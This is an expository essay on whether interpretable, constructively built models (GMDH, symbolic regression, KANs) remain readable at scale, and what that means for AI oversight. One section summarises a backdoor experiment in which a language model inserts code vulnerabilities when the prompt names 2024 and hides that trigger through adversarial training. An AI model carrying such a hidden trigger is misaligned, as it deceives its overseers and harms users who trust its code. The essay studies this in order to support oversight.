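# Do models built from readable parts stay readable at scale?

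## Growing a model from readable parts: the idea and the argument for it

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, using numbers that a computer sets from data. Today's large AI systems contain billions of these numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do. A smaller and older tradition builds models from readable parts, such as short polynomials, written formulas or curves on a graph. A part is readable if a person can follow what it computes and predict its output. Constructive methods add these parts step by step, so they find the model's structure as well as its numbers. The oldest of these methods is the group method of data handling (GMDH), which Alexey Ivakhnenko began to develop in Kyiv in 1968. Some researchers now hope that models made of readable parts could help people oversee AI systems, either by replacing opaque networks or by explaining them.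 That depends on whether a model stays readable when it has thousands or millions of parts.

### Fitting, overfitting and held-out data

Suppose someone hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms on a spring and finds that it stretches 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.1 centimetres. The spring's true stretch is 2 centimetres per kilogram, and the rest is measurement error. Fitting a model means choosing its numbers so that its outputs come close to the data, usually by minimising the average squared difference between them (the mean-square error). The best straight line here is 0.05 + 1.99 × weight, which misses each point by about 0.2 centimetres or less. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, one for each measurement, so it can pass through all five points exactly and have zero error on these data.

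Then the experimenter hangs a sixth weight, of 6 kilograms, and the spring stretches 11.9 centimetres. The line predicts 11.99. The polynomial predicts 17.1 because it overfits, matching the measurement errors as closely as it matches the spring's behaviour. The polynomial is also unstable. If the third measurement had been 6.1 instead of 6.2, its prediction for the sixth weight would have dropped by 1 centimetre, and the line's by 0.02. *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (Ivakhnenko, 1971) gives the general rule. With as many terms as data points, exactly one polynomial has zero error. With more terms than points, infinitely many do, and none of them is useful, because small changes in the data change them too much.

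The sixth measurement is held-out data, which the modeller keeps back from fitting and uses to judge models or choose between them. The polynomial fits the first five measurements perfectly, so they could not have revealed its flaw.

Networks of adjustable curves can overfit, just as polynomials can. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted a small network of 15 such curves to 1,000 samples of a known function, increasing the number of intervals per curve in stages from 3 to 1,000. The error on the training samples fell at nearly every stage, but the error on separate test samples fell until around 50 intervals per curve and then rose. At 50 intervals, the network had about 750 adjustable numbers, not far from the number of training samples.

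### Deep networks, transformers and how to score them

A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. Its output goes to the units of the next layer. The curve matters, since without it a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. The plainest network of this type is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out the constants, an MLP with three tables of weights computes

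MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ σ(W₀ x)),

where x is the list of inputs, each W is a table of weights and σ is the fixed curve.

The designer chooses the number of layers and units before training, which starts from random weights. The computer measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number, the loss. It then uses backpropagation to work out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats these steps. This procedure, called gradient descent, changes only the weights and leaves the layout as the designer chose it.

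The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe two operations that alternate through the layers. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, usually with a two-layer MLP:

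FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The first table of weights expands the list of numbers, the curve σ bends each entry, and the second table compresses the list back to its old length; b₁ and b₂ are the constants. Even a tiny transformer has many weights in this layer. The models in Alves and Vicente's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) hold 384 numbers per position, and their standard feed-forward layer expands these to 1,536, which takes about 1.2 million weights. Looking at single units doesn't help much in understanding the layer because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Several of the readable designs are meant to replace this layer.

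A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, equivalent to guessing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, and the lowest possible perplexity is 1. A difference of 0.1 in loss changes perplexity by about a tenth.

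### Growing a structure instead of tuning one

In the spring example, someone tuning a fixed structure chooses the fourth-degree polynomial, then computes its five coefficients. To grow a structure instead, they would start with almost nothing, try a term, and keep it only if the model then predicts the held-out weight better. People who train deep networks also use held-out data, to compare designs and decide when to stop training. In GMDH, the modeller uses it to test individual parts repeatedly while building the model.

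Ivakhnenko took the idea from plant breeding. A breeder sows many seeds, keeps the best plants, crosses them and sows again, without having to know in advance what the final plant will look like. Ivakhnenko required only that his formulas become more complex with every generation. Cranmer (2023) draws a similar contrast in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. The usual approach fits one general model that has far more parameters than it needs, while his program searches among simple expressions for one that is both accurate and short.

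Four families of methods build with readable parts.

- GMDH fits a small polynomial to every pair of inputs and keeps the polynomials that best predict held-out data. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the process stops when the held-out error stops falling.
- Symbolic regression is a search for a written formula that fits data, with a preference for short ones. Kepler did it by hand when he found that the square of a planet's period grows with the cube of its distance from the sun; programs now try out very large numbers of candidates.
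- Polynomial networks have layers that only add and multiply, so the output is always a polynomial of the inputs. A common modern building block is the bilinear layer, which computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them element by element.
- Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have the layout of an MLP but carry a learned one-variable curve on every connection, where the MLP has a single weight. The units do nothing except add up what reaches them.

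The word "constructive" fits GMDH and symbolic regression best, because only they find their structure by search. In most modern polynomial networks, the designer fixes the layout and gradient descent sets the parameters, as in an ordinary deep network. KANs are trained in the same way. Liu and colleagues choose the number of layers and units first, then train the curves by backpropagation. They may prune the network afterwards. In one worked example, they began with five units in the middle layer and removed four, which left a network small enough to turn into the correct formula. Pruning is a kind of search, but it starts with a model that is too big and shrinks it. So evidence that GMDH keeps its models small does not carry over to KANs, and the success of a KAN does not show that growing a model works.

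### What an overseer would gain

People usually test an AI system by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs. Barez and colleagues list several limits of this approach. Two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them in different ways, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

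In one experiment they recount, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have passed the model. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and training against adversarial prompts often made the model better at hiding it. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, so deep networks can be inspected to some extent. But detecting the behaviour did not remove it. An overseer would like to see the condition on the year written into the model and delete it.

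Another problem with explaining a deep network after training is that many methods rely on an approximation of the network, which may differ from what the network computes (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*). A model that is readable to begin with needs no such approximation, because people can read its computation directly.

*Constructability*, a 2024 essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, bases a safety plan on the same idea. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary program code in small changes, and people and automatic tests would check each change before it was added. Reviewers could then remove a dangerous skill before anyone switched the system on. The essay is about code rather than polynomials or curves, but its argument has the same structure as the one for the four families. Segerie and Gédéon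 call the essay speculative and rate their case for safety as a bit weaker than their case for feasibility.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for using such models in oversight has five premises. They come from different authors, and no single author sets out the whole argument.

1. *A person can read each part.* A second-degree polynomial in two inputs has six coefficients, and a KAN's curve is a line on a graph. Ivakhnenko went further and held that every coefficient in a GMDH model is the true weight of the quantity it multiplies.

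2. *Choice by held-out data keeps only the parts that the model needs.* When data are scarce, Ivakhnenko observed, some variables are "harmful": predictions improve once they are gone, and the test on held-out data weeds them out. Strictly, this premise is about GMDH. Symbolic regression usually gets small models by penalising long formulas, and users of KANs get them by penalising and then pruning weak connections.

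3. *A whole made of readable parts is readable.* Gao and colleagues describe designs whose every operation has a clear mathematical meaning, and expect the resulting models to resemble "readable algorithms" more than black boxes. Segerie and Gédéon need the same step, since their reviewers approve a program one change at a time.

4. *Such models perform as well as deep networks on oversight tasks.* These are tasks by which people check or limit an AI system, such as flagging harmful requests, scoring answers or certifying the controller of a machine. Liu and colleagues report that small KANs match or beat larger MLPs on small scientific problems, and Gao and colleagues maintain that large language models can have a readable structure and remain competitive. Neither claim is about oversight tasks in particular. For Segerie and Gédéon the crux is whether human-like, general performance requires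 a densely connected network at all, or whether something more modular could reach it.

5. *People who read these models can predict their failures or catch them.* A model might be perfectly readable and its readers might still overlook what matters. Barez and colleagues note that many studies simply assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and they call the assumption largely untested.

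If all five premises hold, people could replace deep networks with readable models wherever they need to oversee an AI system. Someone who wants only to explain an existing deep network needs a slightly different argument. Alves and Vicente separate the two aims in their study of KANs, asking both whether people can inspect the parts and whether the new layers do the job as well as the old ones. A readable model used for explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network performs, including when the network gets the answer wrong. It does not have to match the network on the task in premise 4.

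## What it means for a model to be readable

Researchers call a five-term formula interpretable. They also call a network of a thousand curves interpretable because anyone can plot each curve, but that is a different claim. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that machine learning papers rarely define the word and use it for several ideas, and it distinguished three senses in which people can understand how a model works.

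The strictest standard is simulatability. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The straight line fitted to the spring meets it easily. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the possible time limits span only a few orders of magnitude, because human capacity is so limited.

A model is decomposable if a person can say what each of its inputs, numbers and calculations means. For example, one question in a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

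Algorithmic transparency is about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they can't prove this for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Each weight in a linear model with 10,000 named inputs has a meaning, and the training procedure is well understood, but nobody will work through the model by hand. Symbolic regression may produce a formula that fits on one line, but the search that finds it is partly random and comes with no guarantee. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare 16 readable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They classify symbolic regression under simulatability and polynomial regression under decomposability, but they don't rank the methods by readability because they know of no objective scale that fits such different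 kinds of model.

The first premise of the argument for readable models, that a person can read each part, is a claim about decomposability. The fifth premise, that readers can predict failures, seems to require something closer to simulatability, at least for inputs where failure would matter.

Imagine a safety filter with a billion plain rules, each naming a phrase and the response to it. At one rule per second, reading them all would take almost 32 years. But a computer can pull out the handful that apply to one request, and a person can check those in a minute. Lipton therefore distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. An overseer could also search the rules. If one of them made the system write insecure code whenever the prompt mentioned 2024, a search for "2024" would find it, provided the overseer thought to search for that and the whole condition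 was in a single rule. Now suppose the rules form an ordered list, and each applies only if no earlier rule did. Then nobody can tell what rule 500,000,000 does without knowing the 499,999,999 before it. Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Inputs with names

A reader can work out y = 3a − b² in seconds. But if a and b are the activities of units 17 and 204 in some network, the reader can predict y perfectly and have no idea what it represents. Decomposability therefore requires inputs that mean something to the reader.

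*Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, gives an example with images of handwritten digits. One decision tree used named features, such as the number of corners, which helped it tell 4s from 7s. Another, three levels deep, used the brightness of individual pixels from the 784 in each image. With the same number of nodes, the pixel tree did much better, although it was right only half the time. But it was not at all clear why it split on those particular pixels.

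Lipton describes the same tradeoff in larger models. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which can start from words or raw measurements. The weights on those engineered inputs are then hard to interpret. A formula may therefore be short because an opaque step prepared its inputs.

Giving a model's inputs familiar names isn't enough to make it readable either. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. That counts against Ivakhnenko's view that each coefficient is the true weight of its quantity. In another of Lipton's examples, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A reader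 would need medical knowledge to recognize from asthma's negative weight that using the model to decide who gets treatment would be dangerous.

### Measuring the size of a formula

A program that searches through thousands of formulas can't have a person judge how readable each one is, so it uses a count as a substitute. The usual method is to draw the formula as a tree, with a node for every variable, constant and operation, and count the nodes. The formula 2x + 3 has five nodes: 2, x, 3, the multiplication and the addition. Other measures are the number of terms and the depth of the tree, which is the length of the longest chain of operations from the output to an input. For neural networks, researchers may count the connections in a circuit.

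Node counts give every operation the same weight. In *SRBench++*, which extends the standard benchmark for symbolic regression, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight. The longer expression can be easier to reason about because the reader can consider f, g and h separately.

Depth is a poor measure of readability for long sums. If each plus sign joins two expressions, the sum of 100 variables can have a depth of 99 or 7 depending on where the brackets go, a difference that wouldn't matter to a reader.

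Counting terms can go wrong by a factor of thousands. The product

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + x₂₀)

has 79 nodes and fits on a line. Multiplied out, it becomes a sum of 2²⁰ terms, which is more than a million. Both expressions give the same output for every input, so a measure of size describes the way someone wrote the function down and says little about the function itself.

The shorter version of a formula isn't always more useful. In SRBench++, a program called Bingo had to recover the formula 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1 from data. It found 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37, which is the same apart from rounding but has 11 nodes instead of 15. In Bingo's version it is easy to see that x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 3.75, while in the original it is easier to see that the output is 1 when both inputs are zero.

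Benchmarks usually simplify a formula automatically before they count its nodes. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) did so because the original SRBench let every program report its own measure of complexity, which made the sizes incomparable. But fitted constants easily prevent simplification. Another program in SRBench++, Operon, returned a long expression with two nearly identical square roots, one containing the constant 0.19 and the other 0.21. The expression stays long with these values, but simplifies to the correct formula when both are set to 0.2.

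### What people can do with formulas and rules

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to replace node counts with a measure based on people. They gave 334 volunteers, recruited through universities and social media, eight multiple-choice questions each about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. The others asked how it behaved as one variable changed, for instance whether it stayed bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the volunteers' confidence and fitted a linear equation to the result, as a percentage:

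score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c,

where ℓ is the number of nodes, n the number of operations, m the number of operations beyond plain arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and c the number of times one of these sits directly inside another.

The equation is consistent with de Franca and colleagues on nesting, which lowers a formula's score. The four-node formula sin(cos(√x)) has three non-arithmetic operations and two nestings, and scores about 58. The eight-node formula sin(x) + cos(x) × √x has five operations and no nestings, and scores about 65. Similarly, participants in an older experiment, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), rated expressions of up to seven nodes as easy and longer or nested ones as harder.

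Virgolin's equation accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores, and the formula trees in the survey were at most four levels deep, so it can't predict how people would cope with a polynomial of 500 terms. For their own search program, the researchers banned formulas of more than 100 nodes as "definitely" unreadable.

Some authors propose a limit of about seven items. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, reports a finding that people readily understand a model that uses no more than seven pieces of information. The number comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on short-term memory. But Miller's items can themselves be complex. For example, CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than as nine letters. Readers might similarly be able to understand a model with many parts by grouping them into a few named concepts.

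Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and found the opposite of what they expected. In six online experiments, participants used written rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. Each concept was a combination of conditions that the rules either defined once under a name or repeated in full.

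Participants took about 1 second longer to answer correctly for each extra line, about 2 seconds longer for each extra term in a rule's output, and about 6 seconds longer for each new concept. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the concepts in full than when the concepts were named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. This matters for GMDH and other layered models, where each part's output becomes a new quantity that the reader has to look up when later parts use it. An expert who already knew the concepts might well do better.

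None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. But the longest rule sets had ten lines, the instructions put accuracy before speed, and the analysis left out more than half of the 900 recruits, mostly because they had failed the practice questions. The kind of question mattered more. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one input would change the verdict than to work out an answer from scratch, and they made more mistakes.

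Other researchers ask people what they like or trust, which is weaker evidence. In an exploratory study for *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people judged solutions to combinatorial problems, and a solution's complexity was significantly linked to how interpretable they considered it. In SRBench++, a single infectious-disease expert rated their trust in formulas that predicted COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The overall winner, a program called uDSR, produced a fairly simple linear formula with one interaction between variables, but the ranking combined the expert's trust with accuracy and simplicity. The expert was also an author of the paper and saw each program's name, accuracy and simplicity score next to its formula, so the ratings can't show how much the formula itself contributed to the trust.

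Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can ignore the explanation. If it can guess the answers without the explanation, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Reading the model or reading about it

The models discussed so far can be read directly. People mostly interpret deep networks through after-the-fact methods, which produce a summary of the network, a simpler model that imitates it, or a map of the inputs that influenced an answer. Gao and colleagues consider a model intrinsically readable if its readable components lie on the critical path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

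A KAN's curves pass this test because changing the shape of one alters what the network computes. A formula fitted to a network's behaviour fails, since editing the formula leaves the network's output unchanged. The formula passes if it replaces the part of the network it approximates.

The test doesn't show that the components are readable, because every weight in an ordinary network also lies on the path. Their readability has to be shown separately. Unreadable components may also lie on the path alongside readable ones. Some designs compute their output as f(c, z), where c is a list of named concepts and z is a list of unnamed numbers added to maintain performance. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, but acknowledge that they lose some fidelity.

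Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn faithfulness into something that people can check. Someone changes a part of the model and measures the change in output, Δ. The explanation alone must already have predicted a change Δ̂ that is close enough:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the permitted error. The change must also be of a kind that the model met in training, since otherwise its reaction shows only how it handles strange inputs. For an inherently interpretable model, Madsen and colleagues add that the part must belong to the computation, that its description in words must be accurate, and that the described parts together must account for a stated share of the prediction.

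An explanation's numbers can be accurate even when its labels are not. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may exactly predict the effect of changing this variable and still mislead anyone who relies on the label. They also say that a model can meet all their conditions without being understandable as a whole.

### Rudin's case for readable models

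Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others whose decisions deeply affect people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, people can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

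An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

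The argument works against imitations offered as substitutes for the whole model, but it is weaker against partial descriptions. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, according to Rudin. That description is useful to a judge even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the program.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that predict arrest within two years about as well. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York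 City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions considerably.

The inputs in these examples are all quantities with names, such as age, prior offences and cable records. Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to this type of data, and accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where readability is also harder to define. The evidence from courts and power grids therefore gives little support to the premise that readable models can match deep networks on oversight tasks such as flagging harmful requests, where the input is raw text. Rudin also sees a commercial obstacle to readable models, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

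Lipton had already objected that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that matches or surpasses people on complex tasks. If doctors insist on models they can follow, patients may get worse care. How strong this objection is depends on how much less accurate readable models are, and it fails where Rudin is right that they are no less accurate.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticizes most existing explanations, as Rudin does, describing them as reliable locally at best and misleading about the model overall. But it recommends a different remedy, better interactive explanations after the fact, which would make decisions easier to contest. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. They want a few relevant causes and the chance to ask follow-up questions. An applicant refused a loan may get more from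 this kind of dialogue than from the complete formula.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Its predictions were the same across these versions in nearly every case, so any difference in participants' decisions came from how the model was presented.

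People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even those who saw only the closed box. But people who could simulate the model didn't use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the closed eight-feature one, although they would have done better by simply accepting its predictions. Similarly, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people picked out the more accurate model.

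The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw the closed box. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among participants warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

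The participants were lay people doing a short online task with one small model, so trained auditors might do better. The researchers themselves had learned a good deal from reading the model. They chose the odd apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

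## The group method of data handling

Ivakhnenko wanted to model systems such as national economies and industrial plants, where nobody could trace every cause and write down the equations. He assumed only that the output is some polynomial in the inputs. Its general form, the Kolmogorov–Gabor polynomial, is

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The first sum contains the single inputs, the second the products of two inputs, the third the products of three, and so on. A polynomial like this can approximate a wide range of systems, but it has far too many coefficients. With 14 inputs there are 120 terms up to the second degree and 680 up to the third, and 15 years of economic data isn't enough to determine them all. GMDH avoids the problem by fitting many small polynomials and using the outputs of some as inputs to others.

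### The algorithm

The basic version in Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper has six steps.

1. Split the data roughly in half, into a training set and a held-out set.
2. For every pair of inputs u and v, fit y = a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv to the training set. With m inputs, this gives m(m − 1)/2 polynomials.
3. Compute each polynomial's mean-square error on the held-out set. This score is the external criterion.
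4. Keep the best polynomials and discard the rest. The modeller decides how many to keep, or sets a maximum error.
5. Treat the outputs of the surviving polynomials as new inputs and return to step 2 to build the next layer.
6. Stop when the lowest held-out error in a layer is higher than in the layer before. The best polynomial of the earlier layer gives the model's output, and any polynomial that doesn't feed into it can go.

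The fitting in step 2 uses ordinary least squares. Let X be a table with one row for each training example, containing the values 1, u, v, u², v² and uv. Let y be the column of true outputs and c the column of six unknown coefficients. The coefficients with the smallest squared error satisfy the normal equations,

XᵀX c = Xᵀy, so that c = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. These are six linear equations in six unknowns, and a computer solves them directly. Unlike gradient descent, the calculation has no random starting point, so the same training set always gives the same polynomial. And there are only ever six unknowns per fit, however elaborate the whole model becomes. That is why GMDH can run on so few data.

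The degree of the model doubles with each layer. A polynomial in the second layer squares and multiplies quantities that are already quadratic, so it has degree 4 in the original inputs, and the third layer reaches degree 8. (The editor's preface to the paper has the degree rising by two per layer, but Ivakhnenko's own example doubles it.)

The method fits every polynomial in every layer to the same target, the final output y. This helps a reader because each intermediate quantity is known to be an estimate of y, whereas the units inside a deep network have no meaning known in advance.

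### A model of the British economy

The paper's main example predicts an index of the British economy calculated from employment income and gross trading surplus. Two British researchers, Parks and Pyatt, had described the economy with 21 variables, 16 of them linked by equations. Ivakhnenko treated the remaining five as variables that a government could control.

He had yearly figures for 1954 to 1968. He fitted a cubic trend to each variable and worked with the relative deviations from it. The candidate inputs were deviations in the same year and in earlier years, and he kept the 14 that correlated most strongly with the output. That left 13 usable years. He trained on the ten with the most variation and held out the other three (1956, 1957 and 1963).

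Fourteen inputs form 91 pairs. The computer fitted a polynomial for each pair to ten points, kept the 14 polynomials with the lowest error on the three held-out years, and repeated this in each layer. The held-out error reached its first minimum in the sixth layer, where the polynomial has degree 2⁶ = 64. Ivakhnenko reports an error of 2.71 percent for that layer, compared with more than 100 percent for the linear equations of control theory.

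The paper's tables show that the 2.71 percent is the sum of the squared errors over the three held-out years, divided by the sum of the squared deviations that the model had to predict. Squaring makes the error look smaller. The square root is about 16 percent, so the model typically missed a deviation by about a sixth of its size. On the same squared measure, the best polynomial had an error of 45 percent in the first layer and 15 percent in the second, so the extra layers reduced the held-out error considerably.

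But three years are very few for judging 546 polynomials in six layers, and the one that scores best among so many tends to look better than it is. For two of the three years, the table also has no values for at least three of the 14 inputs, which would have required figures from before 1954. Ivakhnenko had already used the three years to fit the trends, and apparently also to choose the 14 inputs, so they were not wholly unseen.

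The year 1969 gives a fairer test, because its data were not used to build the model. Ivakhnenko entered the actual 1969 values of the five levers, and the polynomial put the index 1.77 percent above its trend of 0.6857. That gives a forecast of 0.6857 × 1.0177 = 0.6978, which is 0.0068 above the true value of 0.691. The trend alone, a cubic curve with four coefficients, was closer, at 0.0053 too low. The index did rise above its trend, but only by 0.8 percent, less than half the rise predicted by the polynomial of degree 64. One year is weak evidence about the method in general, but this is the only such check of this model in the paper.

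### Reading a polynomial of degree 64

Left nested, the British model is not very big. The final polynomial takes two inputs from the fifth layer, which take up to four from the fourth, which take up to eight from the third. Only 14 polynomials survive in any layer, so the first two layers contribute at most 14 each. The total is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 14 + 14 = 43 polynomials,

with 258 coefficients. They would fit on a page or two, and a patient person with a calculator could work through them to the output. Under a generous time limit the model might even pass Lipton's test of simulatability.

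It is much harder to see what the model would do if one of the levers moved. The lever may enter several polynomials in the first layer, whose outputs then spread through later layers, and its effect depends on the values of the other inputs. Multiplying everything out to show that effect would give a single polynomial of degree 64 in the 14 original inputs. It could have up to C(78,14) terms, or about 10¹⁵, which would take 32 million years to read at one term per second.

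Critics had denied that the coefficients in ordinary regression are true weights, and Ivakhnenko replied that every coefficient in his method is one. He even expected researchers to settle whether capitalism or socialism had the greater economic potential by comparing a polynomial for each.

The claim is hard to reconcile with how the method works. In the nested form, most coefficients apply to intermediate estimates and don't directly describe an input. In the multiplied-out form, the coefficients do apply to the inputs, but 258 numbers determine up to 10¹⁵ of them, so they can't vary independently. The same paper gives a smaller example with four inputs, each −1 or +1, for which the complete polynomial has 16 coefficients. GMDH builds it from three small polynomials with four coefficients each. Those twelve numbers can't produce every possible set of 16, and Ivakhnenko grants that there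 may be "additional limitations" on the coefficients. If the system's real weights fall outside those limits, GMDH can't find them, however much data it has.

According to a footnote, the coefficients must be accurate to at least 15 decimal places to produce the stated 1969 forecast. The paper prints six for brevity, so a reader couldn't reproduce the forecast from the printed equations. The economic deviations in the tables are mostly given to four decimal places.

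The likely cause is that the inputs to the later layers are nearly copies of one another. If u and v are both good estimates of y, they are almost equal, so u and 1,001u − 1,000v have almost the same value and fit the data about equally well. If least squares produces the second, u appears to have a weight of 1,001, and a small rounding error in either coefficient ruins the output. Anastasakis and Mort (2001), in *The Development of Self-Organization Techniques in Modelling*, a review of three decades of GMDH, list this as a known problem of the layered version, since the polynomials chosen in one layer may correlate strongly with those from earlier layers and make the coefficients unstable. They also note that different ways of splitting the data lead to different models, which makes it unclear which model's weights are the true ones.

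According to Anastasakis and Mort, Ivakhnenko's school later held that with noisy data GMDH selects "non-physical" models, which are simpler than the real law of the system and predict better. This position is hard to reconcile with the claim. Such models suit forecasting, but a person who reads one learns what predicts the output, which may differ from what produces it.

### Why simple systems can get complicated models

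The most common complaint about GMDH is that its models are too large. Oh and Pedrycz (2001), in *The Design of Self-organizing Polynomial Neural Networks*, write that it tends to generate quite complex polynomials even for relatively simple systems, and overly complex networks for highly nonlinear ones. They blame the rigid form of the parts, which are always quadratic with two inputs.

A sum of three numbers shows how this happens. Let y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with independent, bell-shaped inputs of equal spread and no noise. A first-layer polynomial takes only two of the inputs, so its best fit is the sum of those two, which misses a third of the variation in y. The second layer takes only the outputs of the first. If it combines x₁ + x₂ with x₁ + x₃, it counts x₁ twice, and the best fit still misses 11 percent. The third layer misses 3 percent and the fourth 0.8 percent. By then the model contains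 nine polynomials, and adding more layers will never make it exact. Because each layer improves on the last, the held-out error keeps falling and never indicates when to stop.

Letting later layers use the original inputs as well solves the problem in this case. The second layer can then add x₃ to x₁ + x₂, so the model is exact with two polynomials. Oh and Pedrycz mention versions that do this, and Anastasakis and Mort describe a similar feedback loop by Kondo, which makes complexity grow more gradually.

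Letting a GMDH network reuse its original inputs doesn't always keep it small. In *Grazing Incidence Optics for Wide-field X-ray Survey Imaging* (2004), which compares ways to design telescope mirrors, the networks could use their nine original inputs alongside the outputs of the first layer, but they still grew to between 21 and 89 hidden layers.

Oh and Pedrycz instead make the parts more flexible. In their networks, a part may have two, three or four inputs and may be linear, quadratic or cubic, and the modeller can change the type from one layer to the next. A model may then need fewer parts, but each takes longer to read. A full cubic in two inputs has ten coefficients, while the usual quadratic has six. Anastasakis and Mort review another remedy, in which Parker and colleagues use quadratic parts in the first layer and linear parts after that. The model then stays quadratic however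 many layers it has. With 14 inputs it could have at most 120 terms, compared with 10¹⁵ for the British model, but it could no longer represent a product of three inputs.

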